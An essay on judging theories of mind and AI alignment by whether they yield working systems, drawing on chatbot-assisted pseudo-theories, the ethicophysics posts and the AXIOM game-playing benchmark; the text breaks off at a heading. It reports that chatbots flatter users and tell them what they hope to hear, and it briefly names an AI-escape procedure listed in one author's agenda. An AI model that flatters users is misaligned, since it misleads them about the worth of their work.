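# Judging a technical theory by asking for a working system

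## Why people ask a theory for a working system

People often publicly announce theories that they say explain how minds work or solve AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Some readers reply that if the theory is right, the claimant (the person or group proposing it) should use it to build something. They are applying the build test, the standard that a technical theory becomes credible by leading to a new and useful working system. A theory here is a set of general claims about how something works that imply conclusions about cases nobody has yet examined. A working system is a program, model or device that others can run or inspect and that does something useful or tests a claim.

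People most often ask for a working system when they don't know the person proposing the theory. A reader has perhaps five minutes to decide whether to study ten pages of new theory by an unknown writer, and such papers have become more common. LessWrong, an internet forum that hosts much of the public discussion of alignment, reported a growing number of posts that looked machine-written and, in a policy it has since updated, barred first-time writers from submitting any text from an AI model. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), an essay on the same forum, describes a typical case. Someone talks to a chatbot at length and comes away with a new framework for alignment, "often involving evolution or recursion". The chatbot has told the user what the conversation suggested they hoped to hear, so a paper written with its help reads the same whether the idea is valuable or worthless.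 Readers who have already read dozens of worthless ones stop as soon as they recognise the style.

Fluent prose and competent notation used to take years to learn, so a page of them was slight evidence that the writer knew the subject. Readers who can no longer rely on that need some other sign. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, eggsyntax (2025) told claimants to bring a specific, quantitative hypothesis, a public advance record of its predictions, and the result of an experiment that could have shown it false. Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that plenty of good science has no hypothesis or no experiment, but he granted that these steps convince people "without those other people needing to do much work". The build test has the same appeal, but it demands more of the claimant, who must produce something that people want to use.

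### The premise and the three forms of the test

People ask for a working system because they assume that someone who understands a mechanism can usually do something with it that others cannot. A person who knows how the pins in a lock work can open it without the key. By the same reasoning, someone who understands how learning works should be able to make a machine learn something that other people's machines do not. Understanding is not always enough, though, because building a system also takes money, equipment and manual skill.

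People who use this test mean different things by it. In the strong form, nobody should believe a theory without a working system, however good the argument for it. In the moderate form, a missing system counts against the theory, heavily if the claimant could easily have built one and hardly at all if nobody could. In the screening form, readers don't spend time reading about a theory that lacks a system, and they can apply this rule without having an opinion on whether the theory is true.

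On a forum or in a professor's inbox, the demand for a working system takes the screening form. Reading one worthless theory wastes only an evening, but the reader faces the same choice with every new post. The moderate form applies once somebody has read the theory and must decide how far to rely on it, as a funder must, or a researcher choosing what to work on next. The strong form appears mainly in public quarrels. Much of the ill feeling comes from confusing these forms. A reader reasonably declines to spend an evening on a stranger's post, then talks as if he had refuted it. Claimants make a similar mistake when they treat an unanswered email as a judgment on their work.

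### ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion

In arguments about AI, the usual examples of "putting up" are two programs from 2022.

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by the company OpenAI. The user types a message and the program writes a reply. As Wolfram explained in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023), it does so by adding one word at a time. A neural network, which is in effect an enormous formula whose numerical settings a computer has adjusted on a great many examples, takes in all the text so far and computes how probable each possible next word is. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. (The "words" are sometimes only pieces of words.)

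Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. It starts with an image of random noise. A neural network trained to remove noise from pictures then cleans up the image in steps, guided by the description, until the image becomes a new picture.

Systems like ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion became the standard because the public could try them. ChatGPT ran in a web browser, and anyone with a good enough graphics card could download Stable Diffusion and run it at home. This also made the systems hard to fake, because a staged demonstration depends on the presenter choosing the inputs, and here many strangers typed in whatever they liked and saw the results.

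Even people who thought little of the approach behind ChatGPT had to start from the fact that it worked. In *Is ChatGPT Real Progress Toward Human-Level AGI?*, Goertzel (2023) asked whether ChatGPT brought artificial general intelligence (a machine with the breadth of human ability) any closer. He answered "not much, perhaps just a teensy bit", because in his view it lacked the core of cognition. Yet he called 2022 the Year of Generative AI and accepted that image generators had come close to human level at art in some senses. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones he was judging. He was arguing about what ChatGPT meant for progress toward general intelligence, which a working system does not settle.

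The two programs are also awkward examples of a theory leading to a working system. ChatGPT has a setting, called temperature, that controls how often it picks a word other than the most likely next one. A value of 0.8 seems to work best, but Wolfram notes that people found this through practice and that no theory explains it. Anyone who uses the two programs as a standard for theories still has to ask how much theory went into the rest of them.

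### Older forms of the demand

The demand for a working system is much older than AI. People who make it like to quote earlier versions of it, but these quotations don't fit their case as well as they might like.

The oldest precedent is the motto of the Royal Society, the British scientific academy whose Fellows first met on 28 November 1660. The Society adopted *Nullius in verba* in its First Charter of 1662. It takes the Latin to mean "take nobody's word for it", and explains the motto as the Fellows' determination to resist authority and to check every statement against facts established by experiment. By 1662 it had also appointed Robert Hooke as Curator of Experiments to oversee demonstrations. Paulson recalls in *Nullius in verba* (2026) that a Fellow at that time could bring a new telescope, microscope or prism to a meeting and show it working. He adds that such things are hardly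 possible now that science has grown so vast.

In the Royal Society's motto, *Nullius in verba*, the word *nullius* means "of no one". The founders refused to accept a statement's author as the reason for believing it. They did not object to argument, and an experiment can settle a question without producing anything useful. The popular translation "nothing in words", which would make the motto a direct forerunner of "talk is cheap", is wrong. Dawes, writing on a University of Otago blog, notes that the error is so widespread that Stephen Jay Gould called it canonical. The motto can also be misused. *Whose word should you respect in any debate on science?* (Ellerton, 2016) describes how deniers of climate science use it against the finding that human activity is warming the world, though no instrument shown at a Society meeting could settle that dispute.

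The second saying, "What I cannot create, I do not understand," comes from the physicist Richard Feynman. He left it on his last blackboard at the California Institute of Technology before his death in 1988, and the Caltech Archives hold a photograph of the board from that year. Christina Agapakis, a biologist who engineers living cells, writes in Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology* that people in her field quote this line more than any other by Feynman. She also reminds them that he was a theoretical physicist, who worked with equations. Another line on the board was "Know how to solve every problem that has been solved", which Colosimo (2012) used as the title of a library blog post. Given that line, Feynman may well have used "create" to mean deriving a known result again for oneself.

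According to Feynman's sentence, he does not understand what he cannot create. This implies that he can create whatever he understands, but not that anyone who creates a thing understands it. Many people have made bread without knowing what yeast is. The sentence is therefore a reason to doubt a claimant who can build nothing, but not a reason to believe one who has built something. Even the doubt needs some care, because skill in one field may not carry over to another. Feynman spent a sabbatical in a biology laboratory, where his gift for solving physics problems helped him less than it did in his own field. He said afterwards that one piece of work there would have been a vital discovery if he had been a good biologist.

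Programmers make this demand most bluntly. In August 2000 the developers of Linux, a free operating system, were arguing on their mailing list about threads, the separate strands of work that a computer runs side by side. Lokier (2000) had discussed the technical details that day and mentioned that he knew exactly how Linux scheduled its work. He also wrote that he thought a very fast design could combine the advantages of two kinds of thread, using less than 8 kilobytes per thread. The entire reply from Linus Torvalds (2000), who created Linux and had the final say on what went into it, was "Talk is cheap. Show me the code."

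People who repeat the line tend to leave out what happened two days earlier in the same discussion. Another developer, Albert Cahalan, had complained that nobody would send in sensible code without a hint of what Torvalds wanted, or if they expected him to reject it. Torvalds replied with four changes listed under the words "Acceptable solution". He could do this because he was deciding what to put into Linux and knew what he would accept. A reader who says "show me the code" to a theory of mind has rarely worked out what the code would have to do. The demand can also be enormous. That September, during a dispute over debugging tools, the writer of a message to the same mailing list invited his opponent to start his own version of the Linux kernel, the core of the system, and see where he stood in ten years.

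Other communities have kept the form of the saying and changed what has to be shown. Computer-security researchers say "PoC or GTFO", where a PoC, or proof of concept, is a small working demonstration that a claimed flaw is real. Will (2006) evidently considered even running code insufficient. Writing to a mailing list for the programming language Haskell, he proposed "Show me the formal verification", meaning a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires.

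### Reasons for the test, and worries about it

The best reason for the build test is that a working system is hard to fake, because a persuasive argument can't make a program run. How much protection this gives depends on who gets to try the system. Code alone is now weak evidence, since a chatbot will write it on request, and eggsyntax lists chatbot-written code among the common features of mistaken breakthroughs. A system that keeps working on inputs other people choose is much harder to fake.

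Judging the result also takes little expertise. Finding the mistake in a proof about neural networks requires knowing the mathematics, but anyone who asked for a picture of a dog on a skateboard can see whether the picture shows one. This makes the test useful to journalists, funders and forum moderators, who have to make decisions about theories they cannot follow. They may overestimate how much they can judge, though, because it takes someone who knows the field to tell whether a working system is new and whether the theory contributed to it.

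Trying to build a working system also helps claimants find their own errors. A term in prose can change meaning from one page to the next without the writer or readers noticing, but a programmer writing code to compute "coherence" has to decide exactly what quantity to compute. eggsyntax reports that the supposed breakthroughs he had read were often sets of "fuzzy descriptive claims" too imprecise to yield any advance prediction. Someone who tries to build from such a theory soon gets stuck, because the theory doesn't determine what code to write. Discovering this is worth the effort for a claimant whose only other reviewer so far has been an admiring chatbot.

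Critics worry that the test can mislead whether a theory passes or fails. A system may work even though the theory attached to it is false or plays no part in making it work. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, for example, describes modern AI engineering as building enormous networks and training them on enormous amounts of data, without the old ambition to understand minds. A theory may also be true even though its author can't build anything from it, because the idea is young or because only a few companies own the necessary equipment. Some theories concern dangers, and fully demonstrating a danger can be dangerous. Others may be the wrong kind of theory for the test. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, a largely mathematical inquiry into what an agent is, writes in *Agent foundations* that when people ask him for experiments, it feels as though they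 were asking why he hasn't "soldered up a prototype". Finally, readers who use the test to save time will sometimes reject a good idea without reading it, and won't find out that they did.

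## Working out what the theory should let its author build

Before asking a theory's author for a working system, a reader has to work out what the theory would let someone build if it were true. This usually means restating the theory as a claim a programmer could test. "Intelligence is recursive coherence" is too vague to test, but it could be restated as "A network trained to keep its answers consistent with one another will learn arithmetic from half as many examples", which a programmer could try and might find to be false.

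Completing this sentence can help turn a sentence like the first into one like the second: "If the theory is true, someone who knows it can do something that other people can't, namely..." The claimant should be able to produce whatever completes the sentence. The claimant should also write the ending, or at least agree to it, because a critic working alone tends to choose one that the theory is bound to fail, and an admirer tends to choose one that has already come true.

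### Five kinds of claim

Most claims about AI fall into one of five kinds. A single theory often contains several kinds, so it is better to sort each claim separately than to sort the whole theory.

Someone who knows how learning or intelligence works should be able to build a system that learns better, or one that learns equally well with less data, computing time or money. Asking for another ChatGPT is an appropriate way to test a claim to have this knowledge, but hardly any other claim.

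A method for making systems behave well should produce a model that behaves better than the baseline, a model made with the best existing method, properly tuned. The new model can be slower and less intelligent than other models and still show that the method works.

If the claim is that some type of system will fail in a particular way, the claimant should be able to demonstrate the failure.

A claim that something is impossible needs a proof, but a doubter could refute it by building one machine that does the thing. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. A tool that answers correctly for thousands of ordinary programs doesn't contradict him, since he ruled out only a tool that works for all of them. People who cite such a proof against a real system therefore have to show that the proof's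 assumptions hold for that system.

Finally, a conceptual clarification makes clear what a word means or separates two questions that people had confused, and it may leave nothing to build. A good definition of "agent" would settle whether a thermostat, a company and a chatbot all count as agents, but the only visible result might be that people stopped misunderstanding each other.

| Kind of claim | What it should yield if true | Example |
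|---|---|---|
| How learning or intelligence works | A better or cheaper system | Singular learning theory, which should give a cheaper way to find out how a network changes during training |
| A method for making systems behave | A model that behaves better than the baseline | "Stories about well-behaved AI improve a chatbot trained on them": the trained chatbot should break fewer rules than one given the best existing training |
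| A prediction of failure | A demonstration | "Chatbots flatter their users": a chatbot should praise an essay when the user claims to have written it and criticise the same essay when a stranger did |
| A limit or impossibility | A proof | Turing's proof about programs that stop |
| A conceptual clarification | Perhaps nothing to build | A definition of "agent" |

### Singular learning theory

In 2009 the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out singular learning theory, which describes learning in models, such as neural networks, where many different settings of the internal numbers, or parameters, produce the same behaviour. Bayesian learning weighs every possible setting by how well it fits the data. The theory predicts that when several solutions fit equally well, Bayesian learning will favour the simplest.

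Simplicity has an exact meaning here, which *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains using the parameter settings close to the trained one. The volume of those settings whose error is within a small amount ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ as ε shrinks. Researchers call the exponent λ the local learning coefficient. If the data determine all *d* parameters, λ equals *d*/2, and every direction the data leave free lowers it.

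Two models, each with parameters *a* and *b*, illustrate this. If the error is *a*² + *b*², the settings with error within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the error is *a*² alone, *b* can take any value, and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold. The second model's parameters can vary more without increasing the error, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, interprets a small λ as low effective complexity.

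*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes Watanabe's followers as looking for a theory that predicts from first principles how networks learn, with training as a series of abrupt changes. If they are right, measuring λ should make it possible to detect those changes, though not necessarily to build a better chatbot. Detecting them would be useful because researchers who trace a network's computations by hand do so for one task and one stage of training at a time. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* reports that researchers can measure λ automatically for every component at every saved stage, though the measurement doesn't identify which computation has changed. A measuring tool that others can run counts as a working system, so it is fair to ask for one.

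If λ determines which of several equally accurate solutions a network learns, someone who understands it should also be able to choose training data that make the network learn one method of solving a problem instead of another. *Patterning* (2026) studies this connection between training data and the structure that forms inside a model. Success would give engineers a new kind of control over training. A failure would be harder to interpret. The prediction concerns Bayesian learning, but engineers train networks by a long series of small adjustments, so the mathematics could be right even if it describes ordinary training badly.

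### The ethicophysics posts

Claims are harder to sort when the person making them has not sorted any of them. In November 2023 the LessWrong user MadHatter began a series called *The Ethicophysics*, introducing it as an attempt to solve the alignment problem "rather than discussing it ad infinitum".

On 27 November, MadHatter (2023) linked in *Ethicophysics I* to a paper setting out a theory of ethics modelled on the laws of physics. According to the paper, the theory agrees with most human moral intuitions and is easy to compute, and therefore "forms an ideal foundation for solving the AI safety problem". When a reader asked for an overview, MadHatter explained in the comments that love and hate correspond to position in physics, liking and disliking to velocity, and help and harm to force. People tend to like those who help them, and this regularity takes the place of the laws of motion.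 From it MadHatter derived a "Golden Theorem" that unethical actions have consequences for the person who commits them, mainly because other people come to think badly of that person and stop cooperating. A second paper, still an incomplete draft, was to add conservation laws for things such as status and reputation. MadHatter estimated a 75 per cent chance that the mathematics and physics contained no major error, and invited corrections.

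Three days later, MadHatter (2023) posted *My Alignment Research Agenda ("the Ethicophysics")*, which listed four parts: a complete account of religion, another of politics and history, a procedure by which a superintelligent AI could free itself from confinement without hurting anyone, and a description of the human brain detailed enough for reverse-engineering. MadHatter marked the first three "theoretically complete", though all of them still needed explaining or documenting, and withheld the fourth as too dangerous to publish. The post carries LessWrong's "humor" tag, and MadHatter often mixed jokes with earnest argument, so it is hard to know how literally to take each line.

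Readers downvoted several of the posts, and MadHatter offered and paid $1,000 for the most helpful explanation of why. Many of the answers concerned presentation, such as a paper that took several clicks to reach and a failure to mention earlier work. One reader, who had not read the theory, said it would be worth reading if MadHatter summarised its methods and conclusions, showed that it could recover some obvious facts about human morality, and then gave some conclusions that were not obvious, to prove that it did more than repeat itself. Under a different post, another reader argued that anyone able to make a major contribution to alignment could probably make a smaller and more legible one first, and pointed out that Einstein earned a doctorate in physics at about the time of his great discoveries.

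Both requests were modest, and a page or two of prose could have met the first. MadHatter replied to the second with credentials, including a doctorate in computer science, patents and a senior job at an AI company. That was a reasonable answer to a question about competence, but it didn't show whether the theory itself had any consequences.

MadHatter also replied that the German physics establishment had sneered at Einstein's work under the Nazis. The comparison supports the readers' case more than MadHatter's. Einstein had no device to show, but his theory made a numerical prediction that strangers could check. It predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by about 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the figure that Newton's physics suggested. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, fourteen years before the Nazis took power.

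In December MadHatter restated the theory for sceptics in much more definite terms. The post presents ethicophysics as a set of algorithms that suggest decisions to players in a game, each of whom learns from rewards. Players who follow the suggestions should end up cooperating, earn a high total reward and contain any smaller group that refuses to cooperate. The post also defines a measure of success, the gap between what the players achieve and what perfect cooperation would have achieved.

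The theory offers a method for making systems behave well, and a single programmer could build the kind of system it implies. It might simulate players who share a fishing ground where each gains by overfishing, with some players following the theory's algorithms. The obvious rival is tit-for-tat, the old strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, because MadHatter described the theory's basic laws as essentially an implementation of it. If the new algorithms did no better than tit-for-tat, the physics would have added nothing.

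The agenda named a second system in its first step, which was to build the alignment part and make sure that it worked on "whatever garbage AI you have lying around". Companies already train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In a later comment, MadHatter suggested that the training could instead use the theory's version of Kant's categorical imperative, the principle of acting only on rules one could want everybody to follow. A freely available chatbot that behaved better after this training than after the usual kind would have given readers something to examine.

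A correct theory of ethics might help its author make a better-behaved chatbot, but it gives no reason to expect a more capable one or a better image generator. Demanding that MadHatter build something like ChatGPT or Stable Diffusion would therefore have suited only the account of the brain, which was the part MadHatter had withheld.

Even a hostile reader can want to see a working system. MadHatter had separately proposed letting a chatbot respond to its users with gestures such as a snuggle or a slap. One critic thought the proposal absurd and MadHatter a crank, but admitted he or she was curious what the program would do if MadHatter built it. MadHatter told another doubter that a contractor was already working on a prototype.

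### Theories written with chatbots

The ethicophysics posts appeared before chatbots made long theories easy to write. Since 2025 readers have had to sort through many more such theories, and professional science has a similar problem. The Biologist's *AI won’t fix a broken system* reports a study in the journal Science of more than two million preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. Researchers who used language models posted up to 60 per cent more manuscripts. A long reference list is also less reassuring than it was. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), De Vaan and his colleagues found that papers written with a language model cited a more diverse range of work, including more books, but they could not judge whether the citations were appropriate.

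Asking for a prediction and an experiment is a good response to these theories, but an experiment takes time. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* recommends a quicker check first. The claimant gives the theory to a chatbot that has never discussed it, with memory and personalisation switched off, without saying who wrote it, since chatbots tend to encourage people about their own work. Using the recommended prompt, the claimant asks for a summary, a search for mathematical errors, and a probability for each explanation of what the project might be. The claimant decides how much weight to give the answer before reading it. A claimant who gets a bad verdict will be tempted to show it to the original chatbot, which will probably argue that the criticism is wrong.

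This check catches gross errors, such as adding quantities measured in different units. eggsyntax's invented example is a theory that adds the seconds since the Big Bang to a level of "meaningness". The check is less reliable on subtler matters. eggsyntax later planned to stop recommending Google's Gemini models because their answers were too flattering even with the prompt. One commenter thought the question about novelty was badly put, since a chatbot will readily call an idea new. Asking it to search for earlier work is more informative, because chatbots tend not to report that they found nothing.

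In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner suggests a quick way to check, without a chatbot, whether the claimant knows the current state of the field. Someone who says they have advanced particle physics should know the standard model (the accepted theory of particles and forces) and be able to use its mathematics. Anyone with a gap in their knowledge should at least know which paper to read next.

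The post exempts pure mathematics from the demand for an experiment, which makes sense because a mathematical claim needs a proof instead. It also warns readers not to dismiss an idea merely because a chatbot helped produce it, and a later result supports this. Mathematicians who study primitive sets, collections of whole numbers in which none divides another, have since published proofs of two conjectures from 1966, using a method suggested by the output of GPT-5.4 Pro. Other mathematicians can check those proofs regardless of where the idea came from.

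Exemptions are awkward to publish, though. eggsyntax agreed with most of Steiner's objection to the three steps but hesitated to include it in the post, because people fooled by a chatbot would assume that the exception covered them. Sorting claims into kinds creates the same temptation, since a claimant who can't name anything that follows from a theory can always call it a conceptual clarification.

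Strictness also has drawbacks. A commenter who had been working on a project with a chatbot's help recognised it in the post's list of warning signs and felt "crushed and humiliated". The commenter wrote to experts, but none replied, and eventually decided to prepare the work for peer review, since reviewers would be obliged to give it a fair reading.

If a reader has only five minutes, it may be fairest to ask the claimant for two sentences, one stating the claim and one saying what someone who accepted it could do that others can't. A chatbot can write those sentences too, but one specific promise is far quicker to check than ten pages of theory.

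### Asking for too much, and accepting too little

Readers often ask for a product when the claim implies none. They ask for a working system from someone who has proved that something is impossible, or for an application from someone who has only separated two meanings of a word. The error is harder to spot when the theory is about how AI systems work. For example, engineers choose a chatbot's temperature setting by trial and error, and the best value depends on the model and the task. A theory that explained why could be correct without improving any existing chatbot, because the engineers had already found good values. But its author should be able to predict which setting will suit a given task on a new model before anyone has tried it, so readers should ask for that prediction.

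The opposite mistake is to let a claimant restate a theory until nothing follows from it. In the overview of the first ethicophysics paper, MadHatter called the conservation laws "only approximate and statistical", comparing them with the law that entropy, roughly the disorder of a physical system, tends to increase. MadHatter added that people could use their free will to avoid any of them. The law of entropy also allows exceptions, but physicists can calculate how rare they are. For a hundred gas molecules moving freely in a box, the chance of finding all of them in the left half at a given moment is one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. MadHatter's overview gives no such figure for how often people escape the conservation of reputation, so the law would not be contradicted whether a liar was ruined or thrived.

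A claim can also lose its content when a word in it changes meaning. A reader asked whether love and hate, as the paper defined them, could ever decrease. MadHatter first thought they could, then decided that they only accumulate, because this "makes the equations work much better". On this account, a couple who have been through a bitter divorce still have all their old love and have merely stopped attending to it. Physicists often give everyday words technical meanings, which does no harm when they can measure the new quantity. The theory would also need a way to measure love that nobody feels any longer.

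When pressed for falsifiable predictions, MadHatter conceded that the work on them had not been visible and said the theory's predictions were closer to "self-fulfilling prophecies". The most prominent prediction was that any solution to the alignment problem would be wildly unpopular on LessWrong when it first appeared. Ethicophysics was unpopular there, but a worthless theory would have been too. MadHatter also offered to bet $100 against a nickel that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, would find the work valuable within a year. The bet had a deadline and a clear way to lose, but its outcome depended on one man's opinion.

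Restating a theory can be legitimate, and MadHatter's December version was easier to test than the original. A reader can tell whether a restatement has made a claim stronger or weaker by listing what could not happen if each version were true. If the new version's list is shorter, the claimant has weakened the claim and should say so. If the list is empty, the new version can't be tested.

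## Setting a test the author could pass

A claimant and a reader may agree on what a theory should produce and still disagree about how to test it. For example, the claim "A network trained to keep its answers consistent will learn arithmetic from half as many examples" does not specify which sums the network has to learn, how big the network is, what it is compared with, or who counts the examples. In a fair test, the claimant will probably pass if the theory is true and probably fail if it is false.

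The two sides have to agree on the task, the scale, the baseline, the resources allowed, the deadline, the judge, and what to write down beforehand. Active inference, a theory of how living things perceive and act, is a good example for working through these choices because a company built a system based on it, compared the system with rivals, and published the code.

### Active inference and its critics

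According to active inference, an agent acts to reduce the surprise it expects. Surprise has an exact meaning here. It is −ln P(o), where P(o) is the probability that the agent's model of the world gave to an observation *o* before it arrived. An observation with probability 1 has a surprise of zero, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of about 6.9. Computing surprise exactly usually takes too long, so the agent reduces a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise, called free energy. Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, a paper arguing for the theory, writes it as

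F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E[ln P(o|s)]

Here *s* is the hidden state of the world, such as where a ball is. P(s) is the agent's belief about that state before looking, and Q(s) is its belief afterwards. D measures how far the new belief has moved from the old one, and E is an average over the new belief. The agent keeps F low by changing its belief just enough to explain what it saw.

The agent chooses between plans by comparing their expected free energy, which is lower for plans that lead to observations it prefers and for plans that give it new information. If food is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, the agent can find out which by looking into one, and the information gained is ln 2, or about 0.69.

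The free energy principle is more general than active inference, though both are associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Its supporters apply this piece of mathematics to bacteria as well as brains. In *Why I'm Not Into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and theories of the brain, wrote that he had yet to see "any concrete algorithmic claim about the brain" that he could not discuss more easily without it. He gave the example of a lizard that moves to warm spots when cold and to cool spots when hot. One can say that the lizard learns from rewards, or that it "predicts" a constant body temperature and acts to make the prediction come true. Byrnes thought the second description only added confusion.

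Roman Leventov answered Byrnes section by section in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He argued that a general framework is valuable because it is general, and that it helps people discuss AI systems whose design nobody yet knows. He also argued that saying the lizard runs a reward-learning algorithm is as much an assumption as saying it does active inference, and that scientists should find out which predicts its behaviour better. His concrete example was DishBrain, an experiment that Kagan and colleagues published in 2022. They grew human or rodent neurons on a grid of electrodes connected to a simulated game of Pong, and reported apparent learning within five minutes, which they did not see in control conditions. They gave the cells predictable signals when the paddle hit the ball and unpredictable ones when it missed. DishBrain is a better answer to Byrnes than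 the appeal to generality, because the idea of using unpredictable signals as punishment came from the theory and might not have worked.

Leventov also conceded that he found it most coherent to treat active inference as inspired by the free energy principle rather than derived from it. The principle describes a clever agent and a stupid one equally well, so no working system could count against it. Active inference is an account of how an agent should choose its actions, so a programmer can build and test an agent that chooses them that way.

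### The task and the scale

VERSES, a Vancouver company with Friston as its chief scientist, built a working system in 2025. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns simple video games from the picture on the screen. It groups the pixels into objects and sorts the objects into types. It keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, and learns which circumstances make an object switch from one to another. When nothing in the library explains what happens, it adds a new entry, and every 500 frames it tries to merge entries that serve the same purpose. To choose its actions, it simulates several possible futures and picks the plan with the best combination of expected points and information.

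The claimant can choose the task, both sides can use a public one, or the judge can set one that the claimant hasn't seen. The claimant knows best what the theory is about, so a task they choose is likely to be relevant, but it may be easy for reasons unrelated to the theory. Public tasks allow comparison with earlier results, but people who practise on them for years learn their quirks. A hidden task prevents this kind of practice but may not test what the theory is about.

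VERSES wrote ten games of its own to test its agent. The set is called Gameworld 10k and includes versions of Pong and Flappy Bird. Researchers usually test such agents on old Atari games, but *AXIOM*, an introduction to the system on the company's website, gives sensible reasons for replacing them. Experimenters can't easily change an Atari game's colours or physics halfway through to see how a player adapts. Some Atari games also have misleading features, such as the penalty in *Kaboom!* that comes long after the player has missed the bombs.

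The rules of these games closely resemble the assumptions of the program that plays them. Every object is a shape of a single colour and moves in straight segments. Objects interact only at close range, with at most one interaction per frame, and points arrive immediately. VERSES itself attributes AXIOM's success "precisely" to the match between its assumptions and the games' rules. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent with the right built-in assumptions learns quickly, but weaker evidence for active inference, which is a theory about choosing actions.

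A reader can often detect a badly chosen task by comparing its description with the system's and checking whether they match. Fixing the problem here would have taken little work, since each game is a few hundred lines of code. An outsider could have written an eleventh game to the same rules, and then several more that each broke one rule, for instance by delaying the points. A gradual decline in the scores would have shown how well the method works beyond the original rules.

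The task also has to match the claim being tested. Wen's main argument for active inference is that it would free engineers from designing a reward for every job. He imagines a laboratory assistant that avoids splashing acid because its model includes a preference against spills. AXIOM can't test that claim, because it plans to earn points that the games award. Someone would still have to write down the assistant's preferences, which looks a lot like designing a reward.

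Small tests need few resources, so the judge can repeat them many times, but a method that works on a small problem may fail on a large one. Heins and colleagues say they have not used AXIOM on complicated control tasks. It is also a mistake for critics to insist on a scale that only a few companies can afford. A sensible compromise is to run the test at two or three sizes within the claimant's means and see whether the method's advantage grows or shrinks. Claimants can also enlarge the system in stages, which makes a failure easier to locate. *Deconstructing Deep Active Inference* does this for another agent of the same family, starting with a network that compresses images and then adding the components that handle time and action.

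### The baseline

The test compared AXIOM with BBF, which learns good moves directly without building a model of the game, and DreamerV3, a Google DeepMind system that learns a model and practises inside it. Each agent played each game ten times from different random starting points, for 10,000 steps each time, or about 12 minutes of human play. The average total rewards were as follows.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
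|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM came first in six games, tied for first in two and came last in two. BBF and DreamerV3 had hardly begun to learn Gold and Hunt by the end. Heins and colleagues checked that both systems improve at such games if they play for longer, so the result concerns speed of learning, as their claim did.

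Someone should tune the baseline as carefully as the new system. Heins and colleagues kept most of the published settings for both baselines. This protects them from accusations of sabotage, but those settings came from other games and longer runs. People proposing a new system rarely have a reason to spend a month improving its competitors, so it is better to let a critic tune the baseline.

The choice of opponents is a more serious problem. BBF and DreamerV3 have to learn that the screen contains objects, whereas AXIOM has that knowledge built in. The paper cites earlier work on reward-learning agents that also divide the picture into objects, but it doesn't compare AXIOM with any of them. A test of active inference should use an opponent that has the same knowledge of objects but plans only for reward. The paper's ablations, which are runs with one part removed, include something close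 to this. In eight of the ten games, AXIOM averaged more points without its information-seeking term than with it.

Very simple baselines, such as a player that presses random buttons or none at all, are also worth including because they are easy to run. In a game like Drive, where every agent finished below zero, readers could compare the agents' scores with the baseline's to see whether any agent had learned something useful.

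### The resources

A system can win by using more data, computing time, built-in knowledge or manual adjustment than its rival, if the comparison doesn't account for them. If the claim is about quality, the simplest approach is to set equal limits on these resources for both systems. If the claim is about economy, the two sides should agree on a level of performance and measure how much each system uses to reach it.

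AXIOM has between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. At each step, it takes about 18 milliseconds to update its model and another 252 to 534 to plan. DreamerV3 takes more than a second for both. BBF does no planning and takes about 135 milliseconds. AXIOM therefore took at least twice as long per step as BBF, though it learned from fewer steps.

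VERSES (2025) announced in a press release that AXIOM was "39 times faster" than DreamerV3, taking about 10 minutes against 370. An outside firm that ran both programs measured an average of about 475 milliseconds per step for AXIOM and 1,027 for DreamerV3, which makes AXIOM roughly twice as fast per step. According to the press release, AXIOM also needs fewer steps to become competent, 3,175 against 24,207. At the speeds the firm measured, those steps would take about 25 minutes for AXIOM and 414 for DreamerV3, making AXIOM 16 or 17 times faster overall. The firm warned that its figures for AXIOM might include some extra overhead, so the true factor could be higher. Because the result depends so much on how the programs are timed, a speed claim should include the timing method.

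The software around a model can matter as much as the model. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, to measure how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model each screen, stores its notes and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

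Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score for comparisons because the standard harness treats every company's model alike. The other score shows what a customer might get from the model with the memory features its makers designed for it. Anyone testing a new theory of memory would have to keep the harness fixed, because otherwise the software could account for the whole gain. An agreement that named only "GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" would not settle which score counts, and the two differ by 37 percentage points.

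### The deadline

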